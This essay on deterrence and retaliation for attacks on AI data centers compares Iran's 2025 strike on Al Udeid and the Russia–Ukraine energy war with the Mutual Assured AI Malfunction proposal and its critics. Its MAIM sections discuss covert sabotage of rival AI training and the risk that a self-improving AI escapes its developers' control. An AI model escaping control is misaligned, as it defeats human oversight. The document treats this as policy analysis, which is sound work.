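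It helped that each government could describe the exchange in its own way. Iranian officials said they had "smashed" the base, while Trump said the missiles had done "hardly any damage". Iran had also played down the damage from the American bombs, which The Washington Institute interprets as an attempt to deflect pressure for a harsher response. It had played down the damage from Stuxnet fifteen years earlier too. A government that lost a data center might be able to do the same, since satellite photos can show a collapsed roof but not which AI models were training under it.

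### Restraint or weakness

Iran may have done so little because it was unable to do more. Israel had been bombing its missile launchers for ten days. The night before it attacked Al Udeid, Iran fired only six or seven missiles at Israel, in at least four waves. Some Iranian leaders were reportedly pressing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to accept a ceasefire, and others were planning how to govern without him. A government in that position had good reason to fear more American bombing.

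Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that the 2026 war showed Iran could have escalated in June 2025 but deliberately held back, preserving its options while it studied American and Israeli missile defenses. The scale of Iran's later attacks on the Gulf supports this, but Iran had eight months to rebuild before them, so they don't establish what it could have fired in June 2025. Still, Qatar is only about 190 kilometers from Iran, within reach of short-range missiles, and Parry and colleagues said it was unclear whether Israel had damaged Iran's ability to launch those.

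Iran's weakness explains why its attack was small better than it explains why Iran announced it. By giving notice, Iran gave up surprise, which was its best chance of doing serious harm with 14 missiles. It had also given notice in 2020, when nobody had been bombing its launchers.

The two explanations are compatible. Iran's weakness probably made it want to end the exchange, and the warning and the matching number let it do so without seeming to surrender. A stronger state could use the same methods but might feel less need to. The case is therefore a limited guide to how the United States or China would act, since either could keep fighting after a first exchange and would know that the other side could too.

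### The truce and the return of war

The missile attack was one of several reasons for the truce. Trump wanted a deal, Qatar mediated, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had said the day before that Israel was "very, very close" to achieving its aims. The attack helped because Iran's leaders could accept a ceasefire more easily after they had visibly struck an American base, and Trump could let the attack pass because nobody had died.

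The peace lasted eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. Iran's restraint the previous June had not deterred them, and may even have encouraged them. Chatham House notes that some observers had taken Iran's measured response for hesitation or a lack of capability.

Trump's reaction to the next round of retaliation gives this some support. American intelligence had listed attacks on Gulf allies as a possible outcome, according to a Reuters report in Iran International's *Trump was warned Iran could strike US allies*. Yet after Iran hit five Gulf states, Trump said, "Nobody expected that." If he had Al Udeid in mind, he might well have expected Iran to give notice of its next volley too. This is a guess about his reasoning, and the dispute over Iran's nuclear program would have existed anyway. A deadlier Iranian attack in 2025 might have deterred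 the second war or started it eight months sooner.

The Al Udeid attack was stabilizing in the narrow sense that neither side retaliated after it. The features that made it easy for Trump to ignore also made it a poor deterrent, because it did the United States almost no harm.

Iran's 2025 missile attack also hit Qatar, a country that had not bombed Iran. It was Iran's first attack on a Gulf state's territory, according to Prothom Alo's *How Iran's 'telegraphed' strikes on Qatari soil paved way to Israel truce*. Qatar condemned the attack and promised a diplomatic and legal response. RNZ's *These strikes look like an Iranian escalation. They're likely the opposite* reported anger among Gulf countries that had been restoring ties with Iran. Although the attack was a restrained response to the United States, it was an escalation against Qatar, which Iran attacked again, far more heavily, in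 2026.

### When the attacker's data centers are out of reach

A state that lost an AI data center and had no missile that could reach the attacker's data centers would be in much the same position as Iran in June 2025.

A state whose AI data centers were struck could do what Iran did in 2025: warn the attacker, then hit a military base away from any city, matching the number of missiles to the number of weapons the attacker said it had used. That would probably be the safest military answer if the attacker also wanted to stop, but it would not change the balance in AI. Iran could rebuild centrifuges and may have kept much of its uranium. But a government that believed its rival was months away from a decisive lead would get little comfort from ruining a dome on a military base, and its generals might press for a more important target.

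Such targets might include data centers that the attacker's companies had built in third countries. Iran's warning let the Americans fly their aircraft out of Al Udeid, but nobody can quickly move a data center or the power station that supplies it. Advance notice could therefore save the people inside but not most of the equipment, so the strike would do much more damage without killing anyone. The attacker could use the same notice to prepare its air defenses or bomb the launchers first. The host country would also suffer, as Qatar did.

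Malware could reach the attacker's own territory even if the victim's missiles could not. Iran's cyberattacks disrupted banks in New York more than a decade before it fired missiles at Al Udeid, and those missiles could not have reached New York. But the victim might need months or years to get into a well-defended data center, and the attacker might not recognize the intrusion as retaliation. The victim could make this clear by claiming responsibility, though it would then lose deniability.

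Over time, a state that cannot retaliate in kind has a reason to acquire the means. The June 2025 bombing had some of this effect on China, which had not been attacked. Chinese state media worried that the country's underground nuclear sites were vulnerable to similar strikes, according to a US Air Force think tank's report described in The Washington Times (2026). The think tank thought the raid raised concerns about China's need for better defenses and longer-range strike weapons. A government with valuable data centers and no way to strike its rival's might draw the same conclusion before anyone attacked its own.

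## Russia and Ukraine's strikes on each other's energy systems

Unlike Iran, which could not bomb American nuclear plants in return for the bombing of its own, Russia and Ukraine can both retaliate in kind. They have attacked each other's energy systems for years while their armies keep fighting. The strikes have not settled into a balance so far, although there has been plenty of time for that to happen if retaliation in kind tended to produce one.

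### Russia's campaign against the grid

Russia began mass strikes on Ukraine's power system on October 10, 2022, almost eight months into its full-scale invasion. That November, the strikes caused nationwide blackouts that lasted days at a time. By late 2025 Russia had not caused blackouts on that scale again, according to The Insider, an independent Russian news site, but it had attacked the grid again every winter. In the autumn of 2025 it shifted from seeking a nationwide blackout to disrupting particular cities and regions and cutting gas production, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. One attack that October took almost 60 percent of Ukraine's gas production offline.

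The first four figures below come from *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The last comes from the research project Green Deal Ukraina, as reported in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*.

| Date | Ukraine's available generating capacity |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | about 38 GW |
| After the first year of war | about 19 GW |
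| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 GW |
| Expected for the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 GW |
| At the height of the attacks that winter | 10.5 to 12 GW |

Peak demand in a cold winter is about 18 GW. The early losses include power stations that Russia occupied, not only ones it bombed.

Other sources give larger losses. Denys Shmyhal, Ukraine's energy minister, said in August 2026 that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 percent of the country's generating capacity, from a prewar total of about 54 GW, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*. If 12 GW remained, Ukraine had lost 78 percent of that total, but only 68 percent of the IEA's 38 GW, which excludes wind, solar and other generation that operators can't turn up on demand.

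By late 2026, generating capacity was no longer the best measure of the damage to Ukraine's power system. Ukraine lost 9 GW in the winter of 2025–26, and Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону* reports that the energy ministry planned to restore 6.2 GW before the next winter. In early November 2026, President Zelensky said that the country was generating more electricity than it used but still had severe shortages because of Russian strikes (Ukrinform). Russia was hitting the high-voltage substations that carry power to customers. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine has completely halted electricity exports* (2026) explains that nuclear plants had to reduce their output after an attack on November 20 because the damaged grid could not take it all. Within days, some regions had power cuts of up to 16 hours a day, the grid operator told LB.ua.

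Repair crews have kept Ukraine's power system from collapsing. DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, restored power to nearly 8 million households in November, its highest monthly total of the war, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). Almost half of those households were in the Odesa region, so DTEK probably reconnected many of the same homes several times.

### Ukraine's campaign against oil

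Ukraine has mostly attacked oil refineries and export terminals. Early in 2025 its drones disrupted up to 10 percent of Russia's refining capacity, according to *Trump, Putin Agree on Energy Ceasefire, Reshaping Global Supply Chains* (International Business Times). By August, gasoline prices in Russia were at record highs. But Sergey Vakulenko of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, quoted in *Ukraine, Russia shift energy war tactics* (McDonnell, 2025), thought Russia was still far from a fuel crisis bad enough to impair its economy or army.

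The campaign then widened to tankers and ports. In March 2026, Reuters reported that drone strikes, pipeline damage and tanker seizures had halted about 40 percent of Russia's oil export capacity (cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones attack major oil and gas facilities in Russia's Leningrad Oblast*, 2026). In August, Ukraine attacked refineries at least 21 times, and their output was about 30 percent below normal, according to analysts' data (Népszava's *Trump szerint Kijev és Moszkva leállítja az energetikai célpontok elleni támadásait*). On November 15, Zelensky claimed that more than 55 percent of Russia's refining capacity was out of action. Infobae's *Ucrania atacó con drones una refinería del sur de Rusia* (2026) notes that no independent estimate confirms this.

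These percentages can't be read as a trend because they measure different things: export capacity, refinery output and refining capacity. Russian officials rarely give details of the damage, but the governor of Orenburg said in August that a refinery in Orsk might need six months of repairs because sanctions made foreign equipment hard to replace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukrainian drones strike a major refinery deep inside Russia, setting it ablaze* (2026).

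Ukraine also strikes the same plants repeatedly. It hit the Slavyansk refinery in southern Russia at least four times in less than a year, most recently on November 26, while workers were still repairing the damage from September. Drones usually damage a refinery without destroying it, whereas a single Russian ballistic missile can destroy a power plant, as bne IntelliNews notes. By some estimates, the repeated attacks cost Ukraine $1 billion a month.

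### Reprisals or a plan to win the war

Both governments have described their strikes as responses. Vladimir Putin presented the first mass strikes of October 2022 as a response to the explosion on the Crimean bridge two days earlier. In November 2025 Moscow said a large attack on energy and weapons sites was a response to Ukrainian attacks. *Ukraine claims strike that damaged Russian oil refinery*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes Ukraine's energy strikes as retaliation for Russian strikes on its civilians and energy network.

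The timing of Russia's attacks on energy makes retaliation, Russia's explanation, hard to accept as the main one. A reprisal should follow a provocation, but these attacks increase each autumn, a pattern the IEA calls seasonal. The explosion on the bridge might account for a few days of bombing in 2022, but not for a campaign that returns whenever Ukrainians need heating. bne IntelliNews' *Putin’s winter campaign to freeze Ukraine into submission is already underway* reports Shmyhal as saying that Putin hopes an exhausted society will pressure its leaders to surrender. Shmyhal is not a neutral source, but his account fits the season and the targets.

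Ukraine also has reasons other than revenge to attack Russian refineries. In September 2025 Zelensky called refinery fires "the most effective sanctions" and said that restricting Russia's oil industry would restrict the war (Stern, Belton and Abbakumova, in *As Russia pummels Ukraine’s energy, Kyiv hits back at its oil refineries*). Ukrainian officials have said the strikes are also meant to push Putin toward a peace deal, though the Los Angeles Times reported no sign in August 2026 that this was working. Both aims would give Ukraine a reason to keep striking refineries even if Russia stopped attacking Ukrainian power stations.

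But Ukraine has repeatedly offered to stop hitting refineries if Russia stops hitting the grid, as one would expect from a state using reprisals to deter attacks. Russia accepted such a trade in March 2025 but has turned it down since. So Ukraine's campaign seems to be partly retaliation and partly an attempt to weaken Russia, while Russia's looks much more like an attempt to win the war.

The clearest case of retaliation in kind was Ukraine's attack on Russia's electricity supply in autumn 2025. From mid-October to November 1, Ukraine carried out at least 15 strikes on Russian energy facilities, mainly substations and power plants. Militarnyi's *15 Strikes in 15 Days* (2025) cites an open-source research group's estimate that these strikes disabled or damaged 1.5 to 2 GW of capacity. National Herald's *Ukraine, Russia target each other’s power grids in fresh escalation* reports that about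 a week later Ukraine cut power and heating in the Russian cities of Belgorod and Voronezh.

Ukraine's strikes on Russia's power system clearly resembled Russia's own, but they deprived Russia of a few percent of its electricity at most. In Belgorod they affected about 20,000 households, while Russian strikes that weekend reduced the output of Tsentrenergo, a large Ukrainian power company, to zero (Rochan Consulting's *Russian strikes on Ukrainian energy CI*). Ukraine could do more harm by attacking oil. Striking a refinery in response to a city's blackout is retaliation in kind only if oil and electricity count as a single type of target.

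### The ceasefire of March 2025

The longest pause followed a phone call between Trump and Putin on March 18, 2025. Trump announced a ceasefire on "all Energy and Infrastructure", which could include railways, ports and bridges, but the Kremlin said only that Russia would stop attacking energy facilities for 30 days. The Kremlin later published a list that covered refineries, pipelines, oil storage, power stations, the grid, nuclear plants and dams.

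The truce's starting date was uncertain. The Kremlin counted from March 18, but Ukraine did not agree to the truce until March 25, after talks with American officials in Saudi Arabia. On March 21 a gas metering station caught fire near Sudzha, in a part of Russia that Ukrainian troops had held. Russia called the fire a Ukrainian violation, while Ukraine blamed Russian shelling. The two governments kept accusing each other of breaking the truce, and it expired in mid-April.

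The month-long truce on energy strikes probably reduced the attacks without ending them. Russia gave up little, because the heating season was ending and Ukrainians needed the grid least, while Ukraine gave up strikes on refineries, which matter all year.

RedState, a conservative American site, reported in *Trump Announces of Energy Ceasefire Between Russia and Ukraine* (2026) that a shorter pause ran from January 29 to February 1, 2026. A four-day pause in midwinter gives some help to people without heating, but it is too short to rebuild a power station.

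### The truces of autumn 2026

On September 14, 2026, Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to stop attacking each other's energy targets, but neither country confirmed it. Zelensky wanted an American guarantee that Russia was ready to end the war and warned against a temporary deal that might collapse after Russia's parliamentary elections later that week. The Kremlin called the proposal "a very good idea" but said it would not by itself save world markets from shortages, according to Meduza's *Kremlin calls energy truce ‘a very good idea’* (2026).

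Trump tried again on October 11, declaring an immediate "energy ceasefire" in a post that gave no terms. Earlier that day Zelensky had repeated his offer to stop striking refineries if Russia stopped striking the power grid, and had asked for "real guarantees" (The Tribune's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine reach energy ceasefire ‘effective immediately’*). The next day Zelensky said that Russia had struck at least six energy targets. One was a gas station, which a truce on "energy" may or may not cover. A Kremlin spokesman said that talks were continuing but, when asked about Zelensky's separate proposal for a full 60-day truce, replied, "We do not want a ceasefire" (*Kyiv reports Russian strikes on six energy targets despite Trump’s ceasefire declaration* (2026)).

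Ukraine refrained from attacking refineries for two or three days. The Indian broadcaster Aaj Tak reported that Russian missiles and drones damaged 26 energy facilities and left 600,000 people without power on the night of October 14, and that Zelensky told the Financial Times the pause was over. Ukraine then stepped up its refinery attacks from late October, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine hits major Russian refinery as Moscow strikes power grid* (2026).

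The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that the Kremlin had refused an energy truce to keep its leverage over Ukraine before winter (NV's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* (2026)). Russia's later behavior is consistent with this. Zelensky told 24 Kanal and other media that Russia's delegates to talks in Abu Dhabi on November 10 and 11 said they had no mandate to discuss an energy truce. Later that month the Kremlin rejected a European call for a winter truce (Soha's *Kremlin*). According to Al Bayan, Shmyhal said Russia attacked more than 40 energy facilities in the first days of December.

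Much smaller truces have worked. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia occupies, produces no electricity but needs outside power to cool its fuel. In the autumn of 2025 it ran on diesel generators for almost a month, until the International Atomic Energy Agency got both sides to stop fighting around the damaged lines so that crews could fix them. Russia proposed another truce to start on December 5, 2026, according to Infokava's *Russia proposes local ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). Each truce covers one place and one repair job, the agency's experts watch the work, and neither army gains from a nuclear accident. The truces don't protect the lines after the repairs, and the plant has lost all outside power 28 times during the war, including 17 times in 2026.

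### Heating for oil revenue

Zelensky has said that an energy truce would mean Putin could sell oil and gas and Ukrainians would have electricity and gas. Even if both sides acted in good faith, it would be hard to judge how many Russian refineries Ukraine should spare in return for a winter of heating.

DiXi Group, a Ukrainian research center, forecasts about 290 hours of electricity shortages between November 2026 and March 2027 if the weather is mild and Russia does no significant new damage. With heavier attacks, it expects about 2,464 hours (UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026)). By this rough estimate, a truce that held all winter might have spared Ukraine more than 2,000 hours of shortages.

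Russia's losses are counted in money. Oil and gas bring in about 20 percent of federal revenue, or a planned $107 billion in 2026. Damage to a refinery doesn't reduce that revenue proportionally, because Russia can export some of the crude oil it fails to refine. The losses also depend on world prices, which the war in Iran raised, and by March Russia was earning extra from its remaining exports. No rate for converting lost rubles into hours of blackout would look fair to both governments, and any rate they did agree on could be out of date within a month.

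Outside help makes the two sides even more unequal. Ukraine can import electricity from its neighbors, though it and Moldova together are limited to 2,450 megawatts, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the IEA's 2026 report. Donors gave nearly €800 million in 2026 to a fund for repairing Ukraine's energy system. Russia faces sanctions on the parts it needs, and the European Commission wants to ban European companies from repairing Russian refineries.

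The United States, which was mediating, had its own interest in ending Ukraine's refinery strikes. Diesel there reached a record $6.23 a gallon in September, shortly before midterm elections, and Trump blamed the strikes. He pressed Ukraine to stop them whether or not Russia stopped bombing the grid. Washington also threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons sales, according to a person familiar with the matter. That gave Russia a reason to wait, since the strikes on its refineries might end without it giving up anything.

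### What carries over to data centers

A promise to spare data centers would raise the same problem of definition. Ukraine's nuclear plants lost output in November without being hit, because Russia had damaged the grid around them, and a data center can be shut down in the same way. An energy truce in October 2026 would still have let Ukraine strike Sberbank's data centers, as it did that week. If a truce had covered only data centers, Russia could have bombed the substations that supply Ukraine's. Two governments that wanted to protect their data centers would have to name the power stations and lines as well as the buildings, set a starting time, and agree on how to weigh unequal losses, which Russia and Ukraine have failed to do with heat and oil.

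The energy war also suggests that retaliating in kind does little to stop an exchange when the targets are worth hitting anyway. If destroying a rival's data centers slows its AI program, a government has a reason to continue after it has matched the original attack, and it can call each new strike a reprisal. To judge whether that is true, the rival would have to see whether the strikes follow its own attacks and stop when it stops. Ukraine's pause in October was a test of this kind. It lasted only a few days, but Russia kept striking, which was a fairly clear sign that its strikes were not just reprisals.

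The comparison with AI data centers has limits. The strikes on energy, like those on data centers, came during a full invasion, which would have continued even if both sides had spared power stations. People can freeze without heating, whereas losing an AI training site would directly threaten few lives.

Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia can bomb its power stations without fearing a nuclear reply. Neither the United States nor China could assume that about the other. Russia's nuclear weapons have not stopped Ukraine from hitting refineries as far as 800 miles from the Ukrainian border, and Russia has so far answered those attacks with conventional weapons. But Ukraine wore down Russia's refineries over many months, with drones that mostly caused repairable damage, and Russia never lost a third of its refining capacity in one night. A state that lost its leading AI site in a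 single strike would not have months to get used to the damage.

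## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the retaliation it would provoke

Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's power stations and refineries in a war that had begun for other reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a state might attack a rival because of the rival's AI program. It argues that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

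The proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex hit AI supercomputers, but they are not an example of MAIM because Ukraine was retaliating in an existing war rather than trying to stop a Russian bid for dominance.

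### Why a state would sabotage a rival's project

Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons much faster than its rivals, perhaps including missile defenses good enough to make their nuclear weapons useless. Those rivals could not rely on a promise of good behavior. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

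The developers might also lose control of the system, which could endanger even their country's allies. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to work or to go badly wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, but if one of them started a recursion, that gap could become enormous.

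Some rivals would have more reason to attack than others. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument that Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote for TIME, notes that Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in Russia's position might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

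Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as its actual capabilities. According to the newsletter Import AI, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by the US policy research organization RAND, found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Leaders who expected this from their own program would also find its loss very hard to accept, so the beliefs that make a strike on data centers likely should also make harsh retaliation more likely.

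### The ladder and its safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures. The last column of the table is an estimate of what the victim would see, based on past cases such as Stuxnet and the strikes on Amazon, and is not part of their proposal.

| Step | Example | What the victim would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing details of an AI project | Nothing, or a breach of a familiar kind |
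| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrading a model's training | A disappointing model and no obvious culprit |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupting a data center's cooling or power | A sudden outage and a likely suspect |
| Physical attack | Striking the data center | A wrecked building and, usually, a known attacker |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | A military crisis |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because sabotage and cyberattacks should be enough. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, which is a mixed precedent. Iran's response was slow and mild, but the worm also did little to slow uranium enrichment. A state that feared a rival's AI would soon start improving itself might not be willing to wait months to find out whether its sabotage had worked, so it might escalate quickly.

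The ladder has two especially noticeable thresholds. The first is between cyberattacks and bombing, and Americans in surveys favor harsher retaliation for bombing than for cyberattacks. The second is between AI targets and everything else. An attacker that crossed it would give up "data centers only", one of the few limits that both sides might have recognized without negotiating.

The proposal includes several measures to keep an attack from getting out of hand.

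- **A declared ladder.** Rivals would explain the steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a wider war.
- **Better cyber weapons.** A state that can stop a project with software has less reason to bomb it.
- **Remote data centers.** The superpowers put missile silos far from cities during the Cold War, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the same for large AI data centers.
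- **Inspections.** These would help states distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection itself as a drastic escalation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for artificial superintelligence (ASI) might oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity. Without it, rivals could see what a project was doing and stop it by hacking. The drawback is that a project that China can hack may also be open to other states and to criminals.

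Putting data centers in remote places would probably restrain retaliation the most. Gurantz considers killing people in response to an attack that killed no one the most important threshold, and a strike on an isolated site might not kill anyone. Delaney would also keep these sites away from critical military infrastructure. That would make it easier for the victim to believe that the attacker was targeting the AI project and not preparing to attack its armed forces. But a strike is also easier to order when it would cause few casualties, so remote sites could make strikes on data centers more likely, though less dangerous.

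The declared ladder lists what the attacker might do at each step, but not how the victim might respond. Two governments could agree on every step in the table and still have no shared understanding of what a state is entitled to do after its data center is burned down.

### The first blow carries out the threat

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side threatens to retaliate if attacked. If that threat fails to deter, both countries are destroyed and little remains to be decided. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each side threatens to act before the other finishes its AI project, so carrying out the threat means striking first. The victim, whose forces are still intact, then decides how to respond.

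Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently. They describe MAIM as preemption and write that it "doesn't depend on retaliation". It's true that the state making the threat doesn't need to wait for an attack, but whether its threat is believable still depends on how the other side would retaliate. If China expects the United States to answer sabotage with missiles, it may decide against sabotage, and American officials may guess that.

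So MAIM assumes that the victim will stop or slow its project, or at least keep its response small. Delaney states explicitly, as a separate premise, that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that this restraint will come largely from advance understanding. If everyone knows that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance, a government that makes one should see the sabotage as the expected penalty and not as the start of a war.

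The victim has other options, however. It could rebuild at a better protected site and keep the location secret. It could also strike the attacker's data centers in return, which would in one way serve MAIM's purpose, since neither state would then be close to dominance. But if the attacker believed it had acted in self-defense, it would probably see the loss of its own data centers as unfair and might well strike again.

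Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption against Iran's nuclear program. When they wrote, in September 2025, the comparison was fairly encouraging because Iran had responded mildly to the bombing that June. The 2026 war has made it less so. Even before that war, the restraint of a much weaker state was poor evidence that a great power would accept losing a program it valued as highly.

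### Enforcement or aggression

A victim that sees the strike as enforcement of a known rule might negotiate, but one that sees it as aggression will want to restore deterrence before the next attack.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published soon after the proposal, called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defense with aggression. They argue that trying to dominate everyone else is the coercive act and could itself count as an act of war, while a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power.

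The reply is reasonable if both governments agree that a bid for dominance is under way, but they may well disagree. Private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, as Delaney notes, so an administration might sincerely believe it had made no such bid. It would then see a strike on a company's training site as an unprovoked attack on American soil.

Existing norms also favor the victim. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that governments see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms adapt, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That's true, but MAD came to seem normal only after the atomic bomb and years of crises. For MAIM to restrain retaliation, norms would have to change before the first serious attack, and among the victim's government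 and public as well as the attacker's security officials.

The attacker could make its purpose clearer by naming the activity it objected to beforehand, hitting only the project responsible, and stopping when the activity stopped. The most convincing sign would probably be a limit on its own AI program. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, but that a China worried enough to attack would likely agree to slow down too. A mutual slowdown would give the victim something in return for accepting the loss. It would also be better evidence of the attacker's motives than a statement, because the attacker would be giving something up. Each side would still need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

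Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked, because the risk of covert sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can trace it. They also argue that, if other communication fails, early sabotage can serve as a warning to a state that it has crossed a line. Untraceable sabotage can't easily do both, because a developer whose training runs keep failing may lose interest in a project but can't tell which rival objected or what would make the failures stop. It might also blame the wrong country. As in the model by Baliga and colleagues, doubt about who attacked would also make sabotage more tempting.

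### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney compare AI sabotage with seven conditions that, in their view, made nuclear deterrence work.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A missile launch | Gradual progress with no obvious line |
| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | A project may be hidden, or its danger hard to judge |
| A known attacker | Usually obvious | Possibly impossible to identify |
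| Surviving ability to respond | Very likely | Unclear |
| Success of the response | Very likely | Sabotage may fail, or only cause delay |
| Control of the technology | Weapons don't launch themselves | An AI may escape control |
| Mutual understanding | Strong | Not yet widespread |

Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful because MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have been strained, and because MAIM works by preemption. This answers some of the points in the table, but a state planning preemption still needs to know when to act and whether the attack will succeed.

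**When to act.** A state could expand its computing power and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at recursion, when AI systems develop better AI on their own. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that deterrence doesn't require exact lines. For example, the United States has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation, yet no rival has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

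The power grid is weaker evidence than it seems, since rivals may have had little to gain from a blackout in peacetime. A vague line may also make a cautious government hold back, but a government that crosses it unknowingly will feel that the resulting attack came without warning. This risk would last as long as the race did. Sarah Kreps, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the long ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks) raises the risk of miscalculation, and that faster development could therefore improve stability. If she is right, a slowdown forced by sabotage would prolong the dangerous period. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise warns that the phases of the race may be hard to tell apart.

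Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* cites the RAND commentary's objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja see far fewer obstacles to such an attack, because the most advanced AI depends on enormous data centers that are hard to bury, companies with lax security, and supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

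Both claims could be true, because an attacker might badly delay the leading project without destroying the whole industry. But partial success could be the outcome most likely to lead to escalation. The victim would have a reason to retaliate and enough surviving compute to continue developing AI, and the attacker would have a reason to strike again.

Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having a rival destroy it, so it might carry on and hope to avoid the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack is useful even if the state carries on. It could push developers toward less dangerous methods and force them to spend money on protection that they would otherwise spend on research. A state that ignored every warning would also have made its intentions clear.

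These benefits would not fully answer the objection. If losing the project isn't enough to deter a government, the attacker has to threaten something else, such as military bases or the wider economy. That moves the attacker toward the top of the escalation ladder, where the victim has the most reason to retaliate.

Wildeford and Delaney think China might not dare to sabotage American data centers, because it might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They cite the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, which they say allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on much the same American position when they argue that vague threats can deter. But if a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may protect data centers too, and then MAIM would fail because nobody would be willing to carry out the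 sabotage. MAIM could still work if a rival were more desperate to stop superintelligence than it has ever been to cause a blackout. That is possible, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it, but such a rival would also be hard to stop after a first exchange.

**Whether MAIM adds to the danger.** Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of the warnings about escalation apply to any race for superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to attack early even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that inspections and a declared escalation ladder should make them less likely to panic. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that MAIM would lead each side to watch the other's AI with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and race to finish before an attack could come. The effect probably depends on how much of the proposal states adopt. The ladder and the inspections might well calm a crisis, but governments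 could adopt preemption, which needs no agreement, and never agree on the rest.

Stealing a rival's AI model might restrain the victim more than any of these safeguards. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that such theft could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. The victim would keep its data centers and its copy of the model. States have long put up with espionage, so theft would give the victim much less reason to retaliate than a fire at a data center. But the thief would still need enough computing power to use the model, and theft doesn't reduce the risk that someone loses control of the AI.

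### Delaney's odds

Delaney breaks the forecast into three premises and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
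3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development in this way. The same numbers also give the probabilities of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30 percent |
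| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28 percent |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25 percent |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17 percent |

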